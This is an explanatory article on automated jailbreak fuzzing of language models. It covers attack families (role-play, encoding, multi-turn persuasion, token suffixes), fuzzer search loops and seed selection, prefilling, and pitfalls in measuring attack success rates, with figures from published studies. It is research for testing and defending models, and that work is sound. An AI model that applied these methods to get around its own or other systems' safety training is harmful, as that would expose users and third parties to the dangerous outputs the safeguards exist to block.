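# Automated jailbreak fuzzing of language models: which attack families succeed, transfer and survive patching

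## Safety training, jailbreaks and automated testing

Automated jailbreak fuzzing tests large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give a harmful answer despite that training. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand. A fuzzer automates the work by generating many varied prompts and using the model's responses to choose what to try next. Developers and outside researchers run fuzzers to find weaknesses and measure how well a model resists jailbreaks, and an attacker can run the same software.

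### How a model learns to refuse

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. It learns to predict harmful and harmless text in the same way. Safety training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the usual training sequence in its guide to attacks on AI systems. First, in supervised fine-tuning, people write a fairly small number of example answers, including refusals, and the language model learns to imitate them. Next, people compare alternative responses to the same prompt, and their choices are used to train a reward model to predict which response a person would prefer. Finally, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and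 an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In a variant called Constitutional AI, the feedback comes from another model instead of from people.

After this training, a model still hasn't seen the safety rules and must infer them from thousands of examples of their application. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) names this as one cause of jailbreaks, along with the fact that ordinary models answer without time to reason through borderline cases. OpenAI developed a remedy for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The developers put the relevant safety rules into the prompt and collected responses whose reasoning referred to them. They then deleted the rules from the prompt and fine-tuned the model on the remaining prompts and responses, so it had to learn the rules to reproduce the reasoning. Next, they applied reinforcement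 learning, using a reward model that could consult the rules. In an example OpenAI published, its o1 model decodes a request written in a simple cipher, notes that the user is trying to trick it, goes through the policy and refuses.

OpenAI changed the target of safety training again for GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that teaching a model when to refuse makes it depend on a guess about the user's intent. They asked o3, an earlier model, for the same technical information about igniting pyrotechnics in two different wordings. It answered the neutral version in full and refused the more suspicious-sounding one. Their alternative scores the answer, regardless of the user's apparent motive. The reward is h × s, where h measures helpfulness from 0 to 1 and s measures safety from 0 (a severe policy violation) to 1 (fully safe).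 With made-up numbers, a very useful but clearly dangerous answer gets 0.9 × 0 = 0, a curt refusal gets 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a general answer that omits the dangerous detail gets 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, this training made answers to ambiguous requests safer than refusal training did, and the two methods did about equally well on openly malicious requests.

None of these methods makes refusal certain. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it normally samples one from those probabilities. Safety training uses a finite set of examples to shift the probabilities towards refusal, without removing what the model learned in pre-training. The shift may also be largely limited to the first few tokens of the reply, as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports.

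A model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time, with no jailbreak involved. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small open models 876 plainly worded harmful requests, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the output. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests did not get the same verdict (refusal, partial answer or full answer) all 20 times. Even at temperature zero, where chance should play almost no part, the verdict changed for 5% to 12% of requests, partly because of hardware rounding or inconsistent labelling. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while all 15 requests about self-harm got consistent verdicts. Much of the instability therefore seems to occur where the rule itself is unclear. The models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, so these results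 are a weak guide to how the largest models behave.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and filters

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), short for "systematisation of knowledge", is a survey that defines a jailbreak precisely enough to program. An attacker transforms a harmful request that the model would normally refuse into a different prompt, and the model responds to that prompt. A judge, which may be a model, a fixed rule or a person, then decides whether the response fulfils the original request. The judge has to compare the response with the original request because the transformed prompt may no longer resemble it.

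Given this definition, one possible defence is to train the model to treat both versions of a request alike. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) tries this with 100 harmful requests, each paired with a jailbroken rewording. The training teaches the model to answer the reworded request with the same refusal it already gives the plain one.

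Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, although Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI security, complained that people kept using the first term when they meant the second. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the target is the model's own training. For example, a reader might coax a publisher's chatbot into giving away the ending of a detective novel, which its developers had trained it never to do. In prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in text that the model processes. If the same chatbot summarises customer reviews, one review might contain a hidden instruction to recommend a rival publisher. The attack works because the model receives trusted instructions and untrusted text in one stream and fails to keep them apart. In agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf, the hidden instruction may be in a web page, an email or a document, and *Assessing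 Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) lists stolen data and unauthorised actions among the results.

*SoK* (2026), which maps prompt injection attacks, defines a jailbreak by its goal and a prompt injection by how it works, so one attack can be both. Making a translation tool write computer code is only an injection, because it breaks the tool's instructions but no safety rule. A role-play trick sent to a model with no developer instructions to override is only a jailbreak.

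Attacks also depend on what the attacker can see. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs, as any chatbot customer does. White-box access adds the weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would alter the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it. Some services give intermediate access, for example by revealing the probabilities of the tokens they return.

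An attack may have to get past content filters as well as the model's own refusal. The publisher could add a second program that screens questions before the chatbot receives them, or one that blocks any reply containing the murderer's name. These filters leave the model unchanged, and a prompt that defeats the model's refusal may fail against a filter, or the reverse. The literature does not always separate the two. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses "guardrails" for both filters and written safety instructions. A researcher who tests downloaded weights without filters measures only the model's refusals. A test through a commercial product may measure refusals and filters together, and the tester often cannot tell which of them stopped an attack.

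### From crashing programs to jailbreaking models

Fuzzing is much older than language models. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, trace their version to a stormy night when one of them was working from home over a telephone line. Rain on the line added stray characters to the commands, which crashed programs that should have handled them. The three then wrote a program called fuzz to generate random characters and fed its output to 88 standard utilities on seven versions of UNIX. Between a quarter and a third of the utilities they tried on each version crashed or hung. Later fuzzers replaced pure chance with a search that keeps promising inputs and varies them. Fuzzing is still in daily use, and Kilian and Ingram (2026) report in *From Finding to Fixing* that Google's OSS-Fuzz service has found tens of thousands of bugs in open-source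 software since 2016.

Testers of language models adopted fuzzing from software testing because their hand-written jailbreaks kept failing on new model versions. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows a role-play prompt that drew a harmful answer from one version of GPT-3.5 but failed on an upgraded version. Developers collect such prompts and train against them, so testers have to write new ones for each version, which takes skilled people a long time. Yu and colleagues instead used the old prompts as seeds, the starting points from which a fuzzer makes variants, and let the program search for variants that worked again. A software crash is easy to detect, but a person or program has to judge whether a model's answer is harmful, and errors in that judgment limit how well a jailbreak fuzzer works.

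### Four attack families

An attack family is a group of attacks that exploit the same kind of weakness. Four families recur throughout the research, and the publisher's chatbot can illustrate each.

Role-play attacks give the model a character or a fictional setting in which the forbidden answer seems to belong. For example, a user might ask it to speak as a detective who has gathered the suspects in a library.

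Encoding attacks put the request into a form, such as a cipher or a rarely used language, that the model can read but that looks unlike the examples in its safety training. The reader might ask for the ending in Morse code.

Multi-turn persuasion spreads an attack over several messages, none of which looks alarming on its own. For example, if a model has been told not to reveal the culprit in a mystery novel, a reader can ask who the characters are, then which of them had an alibi, and keep asking until only one name is left.

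Token suffixes are strings of tokens that a program finds by optimisation and adds to the end of a request to make the model more likely to comply. For example, the reader's request asks directly who did it and ends with a line of letters and punctuation that means nothing to a person.

Real attacks often combine several families. A role-play may unfold over ten messages or contain an encoded passage, so anyone counting successes by family must decide where to put it. Xu and colleagues sort attacks into seven types and classify each by its dominant mechanism, so a fuzzer that varies hand-written templates counts as "template-based" whatever the templates contain. Hong and colleagues, who reviewed 272 studies, give an attack every label that fits. Single labels are easier to rank, but they hide the combinations. The choice of labels matters because Hong and colleagues found that one category's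 lead over another could reverse when they left out a single method.

### What an attack success rate measures

Most of the evidence on these families is reported as an attack success rate (ASR), the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. The definition of an attempt varies between studies.

Suppose a tester writes five jailbreak prompts for each of ten harmful requests, and the judge marks five of the 50 responses as successful. Counted per prompt, the attack success rate (ASR) is 5/50, or 10%. Many studies instead count a request as a success if any of its prompts worked. If the five successes came from five different requests, the ASR is then 5/10, or 50%. If all five came from one request, it is 1/10, or 10%.

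The gap widens with the number of tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 10%, this is 41% after five tries and 88% after 20. A fuzzer's tries are not independent, because each builds on earlier ones, but a larger query budget (the number of calls to the target model that an attack may use) still raises the per-request success rate, even if the prompts get no better.

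Some published comparisons have been misleading because they gave one attack more tries than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study that reported an attack success rate of 89% for a new attack on a Llama 2 model, against 31% for an established token-suffix method. The new attack had sampled 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the suffix method had only one response per request. Even a request that succeeds one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

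Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 requests, without any jailbreak, to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study, which also allowed about 50 tries, had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge. The 83% should be discounted somewhat because, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge, many of the 160 requests were not really harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), and the earlier study had found that 31% of them got through on a single plain try. Even so, a best-of-50 score is weak evidence of a jailbreak's effectiveness unless the study also reports the success rate for 50 tries without the jailbreak.

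Best-of-many counting also gives the same score to an attack that works once in 50 tries and one that works nearly every time. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running each finished attack against the target many times to measure its success rate. This rate matters to an attacker because time and tokens cost money.

The judge's errors also affect the measured ASR, and they need not cancel out. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two models that both give harmful answers in half of all attempts, and a judge that classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. The measured ASRs can still be 60% and 46% if, for one model, the judge catches 90% of the real successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60), while for the other it catches 76% and wrongly counts 16%. Something similar has happened in practice. In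 one study, two judges often misclassified a type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. When Hong and colleagues changed only the description of the harmful behaviour given to a judge, the measured success rate changed even though the responses were identical.

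## How a jailbreak fuzzer searches

A fuzzer needs a judge throughout its search because each verdict determines which prompts it keeps and varies next. Yu, Lin and colleagues described an early fuzzer of this kind in *GPTFUZZER* (2023), and later fuzzers build on it. In 2024, Yu and colleagues published a revised version, LLM-Fuzzer, which runs the same search loop.

Both programs start with a pool of 77 templates that people had written and shared online. A template is a jailbreak prompt with a blank where the harmful request goes. For the publisher's chatbot, one might describe a detective addressing the suspects in a library and leave a blank for the reader's question. In each round, the fuzzer picks a template from the pool as its seed, has a language model alter it, fills in the blank and sends the result to the target. The judge then labels whether the response counts as a jailbreak.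 If it does, the altered template joins the pool and can become a seed in a later round. Otherwise the fuzzer discards the altered template. The loop ends when the fuzzer reaches its goal or uses up its query budget.

A fuzzer may target one request or many. With one request, each round uses a single query and the search stops at the first success. To find templates that work more widely, Yu and colleagues tried each new template on 100 requests and scored it by the share on which it succeeded. A budget of 50,000 queries therefore covers only 500 templates.

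Software fuzzers often change bytes of their inputs at random, which would turn most prompts into nonsense. GPTFuzzer uses ChatGPT to make the changes instead. ChatGPT can reword a template, lengthen it, shorten it, combine it with another or write a new one in the same style. It runs at temperature 1, so the same instruction applied to the same template gives different results each time.

The mix of mutations seems to matter more than any one of them. When Yu and colleagues allowed GPTFuzzer only one kind at a time, combining templates worked best and shortening them worst. Against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the best template succeeded on 47% of the 100 requests with combining alone and 23% with shortening alone, compared with 60% when all five kinds were available. For LLM-Fuzzer, they removed one kind at a time, and the best template's success rate fell by only 2 to 6 percentage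 points. The full version's results had a standard deviation of about 3 points over five runs, so the smaller drops may be due to chance.

### Choosing the next seed

Choosing a seed is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each pull on a new machine is one fewer on the best machine found so far, but a gambler who never tries new machines may miss a better one. For a fuzzer, the seeds are the machines and a successful jailbreak is the payout.

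A common solution is the upper-confidence-bound rule, which gives each seed a score and picks the highest:

score = mean success + √(2 ln N / n)

Here N is the total number of tries so far and n is the number that used this seed. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the fuzzer tries the seed more often and grows slowly while the fuzzer tries other seeds.

Suppose a fuzzer has made 22 tries with two seeds. One seed has succeeded 6 times in 20, so its score is 0.30 + √(2 ln 22 / 20), or about 0.86. The other has failed both times, so its score is 0 + √(2 ln 22 / 2), or about 1.76. The fuzzer picks the second seed because two tries are too few to judge it by. If that seed keeps failing, its score drops below the first seed's after seven more tries, and the fuzzer switches back. GPTFuzzer's version of the formula multiplies the square-root term by an adjustable constant and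 divides by n + 1 instead of n, the seed's number of tries, so that an untried seed also gets a finite score.

Yu and colleagues used this rule only as a comparison, because they worried that an early success would keep the fuzzer working on one seed and its descendants. Their own method, MCTS-Explore, arranges the templates in a tree, with each new template below the one it came from. The fuzzer starts at the top and repeatedly moves to the child with the best score, where N now counts visits to the parent. It has a 10% chance of stopping at each step, so it can reuse a good older template instead of always continuing to one with no descendants, as an ordinary tree search would. To discourage long chains of descendants, MCTS-Explore also reduces the reward for a success by 0.1 per level of the tree, to a minimum of 0.2.

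In the LLM-Fuzzer tests on the same Llama 2 model, the best template worked on 34% of the requests when the program chose seeds at random, 54% with the upper-confidence-bound rule and 58% with MCTS-Explore. Most of the benefit therefore came from using past results at all. The 4-point difference between the two rules is not much more than the variation between runs, and *TURBOFUZZLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite ranking in a fuzzer based on GPTFuzzer. On GPT-4o, that fuzzer succeeded on 98% of 200 requests with a simpler bandit rule and 72% with tree search.

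A much cruder change made a bigger difference. Their fuzzer stops testing a template once its consecutive failures equal a tenth of the request list. Without this shortcut, the share of requests broken fell to 31%, because the fuzzer used so many of its 4,000 queries on templates that kept failing.

### A fallible judge in place of a crash

Software fuzzers get much better feedback. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) explains that a fuzzer such as AFL measures coverage, meaning which parts of a program's code an input reaches, and prioritizes seeds that reach unexplored parts. Suppose a program crashes only if a file begins with four particular bytes, which it checks one at a time. A random guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of getting all four right. Coverage shows when the first byte is correct, because the program moves on to the next check. The fuzzer can then keep that byte and work on the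 second, so it needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries.

A jailbreak fuzzer with black-box access has no such signal, and GPTFuzzer reduces each response to a success or a failure. A prompt that almost worked gets the same zero as one that came nowhere close, and the fuzzer discards both. Testing each template on many requests helps a little, since a template that succeeds on 18 of 20 requests scores 0.9 and one that succeeds on two scores 0.1. But a template that fails on every request still scores zero, however close it came.

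In *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) tried to recover some of the missing information from a second model. Their fuzzer, TriageFuzz, runs each candidate prompt through an open-weight model and uses that model's internal activations to estimate how likely it is to refuse. These estimates let the fuzzer decide which parts of a prompt to alter and which candidates to pursue without querying the target. This can work only if different models tend to refuse the same prompts. They found that most pairs of models ranked prompts similarly, often with a correlation close to 0.9. However, their test set mixed openly harmful prompts with harmless ones, so some of that agreement reflects how easy the two are to tell apart. It doesn't show that models agree equally well about disguised versions of the same request, which a fuzzer has to compare.

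Jailbreak fuzzers also lack the crash that signals a bug in ordinary software, so they rely on a judge that can make mistakes. To build GPTFuzzer's judge, Yu and colleagues labelled 7,700 ChatGPT responses by hand and used most of them to train a small language model called RoBERTa. On the remaining 1,540, it caught 94% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the other responses. It was also fast, which matters because a fuzzer can need tens of thousands of verdicts. RoBERTa labelled the 1,540 responses in 37 seconds, while GPT-4 took 87 minutes and was less accurate.

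When real successes are rare, even a 2.7% error rate can make most apparent successes false. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 responses are real jailbreaks. The judge will catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 27 others, so three-quarters of the apparent successes are false. If the fuzzer is working on a single request, one false success ends the search.

When the fuzzer tries each template on 100 requests, one apparent success is enough to put the template in the pool. If the judge's errors were independent, a template that never worked would have a 94% chance of getting in. The minimum reward makes this worse, because the parent seed gets a reward of 0.2 instead of 0.01 when only one response out of 100 is flagged. But the errors probably cluster, since Yu and colleagues say that people also usually find the misclassified responses hard to judge. That would keep some bad templates out,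 but it would also steer the search towards templates that produce ambiguous answers.

A cruder judge can send the search in the wrong direction. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models and scored the responses in several ways. One judge, which counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, gave a 96% success rate to an attack that translates requests into rarely used languages. Another judge, a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing, gave the same attack 2.7%. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 responses selected for review only translated the request back into English. A fuzzer guided by the first judge would fill its pool with prompts that produce translations.

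### How much repeated tries help

A fuzzer can make up for poor feedback by trying many prompts. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works 5% of the time therefore has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries, and a 99.4% chance in 100. A model that stops 19 prompts out of 20 offers little protection against a program that can send hundreds.

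Real searches do not follow this formula closely, partly because some requests are harder to break than others. Suppose half of all requests have a 10% chance of being broken on each try and the other half have no chance. The average is still 5%, but after 20 tries the fuzzer has broken only 44% of the requests, and it can never break more than half.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this effect in the results of Best-of-N, an attack that keeps sending randomly altered versions of a request. They analysed 159 harmful requests. For any single request, the results followed the formula. The average over all the requests rose more slowly, because a small group with very low chances held out long after the rest had fallen. For most of the models they studied, the average success rate after K tries fitted a power law:

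−ln(average success rate) ≈ a × K^(−b)

The constants a and b depend on the model. When the success rate is high, the left-hand side is roughly the share of requests still unbroken. If b were 0.5, halving that share would take four times as many tries. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Best-of-N eventually broke every request on it, so no resistant group slowed the average down.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success rates do not follow the power law cleanly. Its model assumes a different spread of difficulty across requests, so the disagreement is about the shape of the curve and how far anyone can extrapolate it. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) also estimates the chance of success from data instead of assuming one fixed value.

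Repeated attempts can succeed much less often than they would if each try were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The test used prompt injections, not jailbreaks, but the same arithmetic applies. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If tries were independent, at least one would have succeeded 38% of the time after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

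Tries are also not independent. Templates descended from the same seed share much of their wording, so a request that fails with one is likely to fail with the others. Goel and colleagues found that GPTFuzzer's templates often succeeded on the same requests and failed on the harder ones. In the extreme case, an attack has a fixed list of templates and the target runs at temperature zero. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) stop counting such an attack's tries once it has used every template, because any further try would repeat an earlier one.

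Dependence between tries can also help the attacker, since a fuzzer that learns from its successes can raise its chance of success per try as it goes. The LLM-Fuzzer tests used requests for which none of the 77 original templates could jailbreak either of the two target models. The fuzzer still succeeded on most of these requests with altered versions of those templates. The formula for independent tries can therefore underestimate a fuzzer's chance of success as well as overestimate it.

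### What the seed pool leaves out

The choice of seed templates affects how quickly a fuzzer works and what it can find. Yu and colleagues ran GPTFuzzer on 46 requests for which none of the human-written templates had jailbroken Llama 2, allowing up to 500 queries per request. Starting from all 77 templates, the fuzzer succeeded on 43 requests and used an average of 178 queries per request. Starting from the five templates that had worked best on other requests, it succeeded on all 46 and used an average of 22 queries.

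Counting the queries used to find the five best templates reduces this saving. The researchers had first tried all 77 templates on 100 requests, which took 7,700 queries to the same model, or about 167 more for each of the 46 requests. Good seeds save queries overall only if the tester can reuse them on many more requests or already knows which ones to choose.

Poor seeds can still be useful, because variants of a template that fails as written may succeed. Using only templates that had failed on every request to Llama 2, the fuzzer still succeeded on 21 of the 46 requests. Yu and colleagues suggest that these templates contain workable techniques, but in a form that was too weak or that the model's safety training had specifically covered.

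Attacks unlike anything in its pool are much harder for the fuzzer to reach. Yu and colleagues kept only templates that could take any request and work in a single message. They left out some that needed rewriting for each request, including one that split the request into pieces. They also converted multi-turn templates to single-turn ones. For example, if a template asked the model to confirm its instructions before the user sent the harmful request, they put everything into the first message. Each try then needed only one query, but the converted templates lost the conversation that multi-turn attacks rely on.

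The mutations add little of what the seeds lack. They change the text around a request but not the request itself, so GPTFuzzer does not search for new ways to encode it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the new templates often share expressions and structures with the old ones and that the program has difficulty finding new kinds of attack. Its successes therefore show that certain single-message templates can work, but not that encoding or multi-turn attacks are weaker, because GPTFuzzer did not test those families fairly.

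Adding new kinds of mutation widens the search. Goel and colleagues described GPTFuzzer's range of mutations as quite limited and added five more, including one that discourages the usual wording of a refusal. Removing all five lowered their fuzzer's success rate on GPT-4o from 98% to 54%.

A fuzzer that searches a different pool can find a different family of attacks. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fuzzer called Mastermind, which searches combinations of conversational strategies. It represents each combination as a list of ones and zeros showing which strategies are on. Mastermind turns the list into a plan, carries out the conversation and uses the judge's highest severity score as the combination's score. It then favours high-scoring combinations when it creates the next generation. Even 20 strategies would give about a million combinations,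 so it cannot try them all. Testing each one also takes several messages, which GPTFuzzer avoided.

### Attacker models that learn from refusals

PAIR and TAP, two other automated methods, also use a language model to write prompts, but their attacker model sees the target's response to the last prompt and uses it to rewrite the prompt. PAIR repeats the cycle until it succeeds or runs out of tries. TAP follows several lines of rewriting at once, as branches of a tree, and drops unpromising ones to save queries.

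In GPTFuzzer, the model that alters the templates never sees the target's response. Suppose a publisher's chatbot refuses a question and explains that it cannot name the murderer in a novel. In PAIR and TAP, the attacker model can read that explanation and ask about alibis instead. GPTFuzzer records a failure and moves on to another template, which may have the same fault. But its templates have a blank for the request, so a tester can reuse a successful one on hundreds of requests, while PAIR and TAP normally write a new prompt for each request.

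Adapting an attack to the target's responses seems to matter more as models improve. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. Most successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated tries, while fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked.

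The two approaches also use resources differently. Producing one good prompt may take many calls to an attacker model, but the attacker can run that model privately. Chen and colleagues point out that commercial providers limit and charge for calls to a target model, and may suspend an account after repeated failed jailbreaks. For this reason, He and colleagues compared 11 attacks at an equal number of target calls. With 100 calls per request, TAP succeeded on 70% of requests on average over five models, PAIR on 61% and GPTFuzzer on 44%, though GPTFuzzer's developers had allowed it up to 500 calls.

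The best method can depend on the number of calls allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had succeeded on 60.5% of requests after five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, which uses no attacker model and only varies the prompt at random. After 100 calls, Best-of-N had succeeded on 96% and TAP on 91.5%.

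## Why role-play, encoding and token suffixes get past safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argues that safety training fails in two ways. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions and write plausible text conflict with its training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalisation, where a prompt takes a form that the model learned to understand in pre-training but that its safety training never covered.

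"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested about 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests based on ones that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to test their own models. The researchers labelled the responses by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 requests and Claude answered none.

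### Competing objectives and role-play

Suppose a reader tells the publisher's chatbot to begin its reply with a cheerful promise to reveal everything, and then asks who the murderer is. The instruction about the opening is harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions. Once the chatbot has written the promise, a refusal is an unlikely continuation, because people who write such a promise rarely refuse in the next sentence. Instruction training and pretraining therefore both favour an answer, while only safety training favours a refusal.

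Wei and colleagues tested this idea by changing one detail at a time. When they told GPT-4 to start with an enthusiastic agreement, it answered 7 of the 32 requests. With a neutral greeting instead, it answered 2. When they ruled out the usual wording of a refusal, it answered 8. When they reversed those rules, so that the prompt encouraged apologies and caveats, it answered none. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the effect depends on the content of the added instructions, not just their presence.

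Role-play uses the same conflict. A typical role-play prompt gives detailed instructions about a character, so the model can follow them only by staying in character. Many of these prompts also ask the model to start its reply with the character's name, which makes an in-character continuation more likely. The best role-play prompt that Wei and colleagues tested got GPT-4 to answer 24 of the 32 requests.

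A fictional setting can also mislead a model about the user's purpose, which is why Hong and colleagues list it as a separate weakness. If the chatbot mistakes a question about the murderer for a request for help with the reader's own novel, it may not recognize that a rule applies. Its objectives then hardly conflict, and the failure is closer to misunderstanding the request.

Developers can train models directly against role-play attacks. The prompt that worked well on GPT-4 never worked on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic appears to have trained to refuse harmful role-play. Claude also refused a harmless request inside the same role-play prompts, so it seems to have learned to reject the format as well as harmful requests. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one other method still worked on Claude.

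A persona can also change how well a model resists attacks that involve no role-play. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) gave target models different personas and attacked them with optimised suffixes. The persona a model had when it replied strongly affected its susceptibility, while preparing the attack for that persona added little. This is only indirect evidence about role-play attacks, because in those the user supplies the character.

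### Mismatched generalisation and encoding

Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, including ciphers, computer code and many languages. Wei and colleagues tested this gap with Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. GPT-4 answered 11 of the 32 requests when both the request and the reply were in Base64, 3 when only the request was encoded, and 2 when only the reply was. Encoding the reply may help the attack because the model also takes its own partial answer as input, and a readable partial answer can still lead it to stop.

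Safety training has a similar gap in rare languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translated 572 harmful requests into 13 languages and sent them to three small open models without any other disguise. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the English requests, 29% of the Korean ones and 83% of those in Yoruba, a West African language. Gemma 2 9B went from 0.4% in English to 57% in Yoruba. These figures may overstate the harm because a classifier checked only whether each reply was a refusal. Many of the replies counted as compliance may not have answered the question, as Nguyen and colleagues found with another rare-language attack.

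Writing a request as code, or asking for the answer in a data format, can exploit the same weakness. The model processes the code and carries out the task, but its safety training may have included few examples of refusing requests in these forms.

All of these attacks work only if the model can understand the disguised request. GPT-3.5 answered only one of the 32 requests in Base64 because it could not read them, so this result doesn't show that it is safer than GPT-4. Wei and colleagues labelled 91% of its replies unclear, and it also failed on a harmless request in Base64. GPT-4 had the same trouble with a simple cipher that replaces each letter with another, and 62% of its replies were unclear.

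Jailbreak attacks turn harmful answers into harmless ones often enough to distort comparisons between models. Hong and colleagues measured this by sending the same requests plainly and through 16 attacks. On average, it happened for 20.3% of requests to five small open models and 4.2% of requests to six commercial models. In some cases the small models could not parse text that an attack had reversed or rewritten as code. One of them, Ministral 8B, gave harmful answers to 55% of the plain requests but only 25% of the attacked ones.

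The gap between the two groups is partly due to their different baselines. The open models gave harmful answers to 36% of the plain requests and the commercial models to 10.3%, so the open models' rate had more room to fall. Relative to these baselines, the attacks reduced harmful answers by about 56% for the open models and 41% for the commercial ones. The groups may therefore differ less in failed decoding than the raw figures suggest.

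Stronger models also give better answers to encoded questions. Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested multiple-choice biology and science questions with 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers (*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, 2026). Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its usual accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. In transcripts from three models, successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (0.79). The larger Opus 4.5 could read four ciphers that Haiku could not. These tests measured answer quality, not how often the models refused, but they show that an attacker who uses a cipher loses less answer quality on a stronger model.

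### Token suffixes and the start of a reply

A token suffix tells no story and encodes nothing. The search that finds it has a narrow aim, which is to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. If s is the suffix and t₁ to tₖ are the tokens of a compliant opening, the program looks for the s that gives the highest value of

log P(t₁ … tₖ | request, s) = Σ log P(tᵢ | request, s, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

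The formula adds up how likely the model is to produce each token of the opening, given everything before it. The formula doesn't include the harmful answer. The attacker relies on the model to continue with that answer after producing an opening that accepts the request.

Token suffixes work because safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* argues. The probability of a harmful reply is the probability of a compliant opening multiplied by the probability that the rest of the answer follows it. Training can make this product tiny by reducing only the probability of the opening. For example, if the opening has a probability of 0.001 and the rest follows with probability 0.6, the harmful reply has a probability of 0.0006. A suffix that raises the opening's probability to 0.5 raises the reply's probability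 to 0.3, even though the probability that the rest follows is still 0.6.

On harmful answers, the predictions of safety-trained Llama 2 and Gemma differed sharply from those of versions that had only been pre-trained, but mostly in the first few tokens. Starting the pre-trained Llama 2's replies with the first words of a refusal cut its rate of harmful answers from 69% to as little as 2%. Although this version had not been trained to refuse, it had learned how a refusal normally continues.

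Conversely, when the researchers started the safety-trained Llama 2's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to give harmful content 42% of the time, and 57% of the time when they supplied 40 tokens. This technique, called prefilling, requires software that lets the user write the start of the model's reply. A token suffix is meant to get the same result through the prompt alone.

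The usual training methods do little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't begin to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that almost always opens with a refusal produces hardly any harmful openings for the reward model to penalise.

To test whether this caused the weakness, the researchers trained Llama 2 further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. They also included ordinary requests so that the model would stay helpful. Five-token prefilling then succeeded 2.8% of the time instead of 42%. The success rate of a token-suffix attack fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19% on another. So shallow training seems to explain most of the success of prefilling but only part of the success of suffixes.

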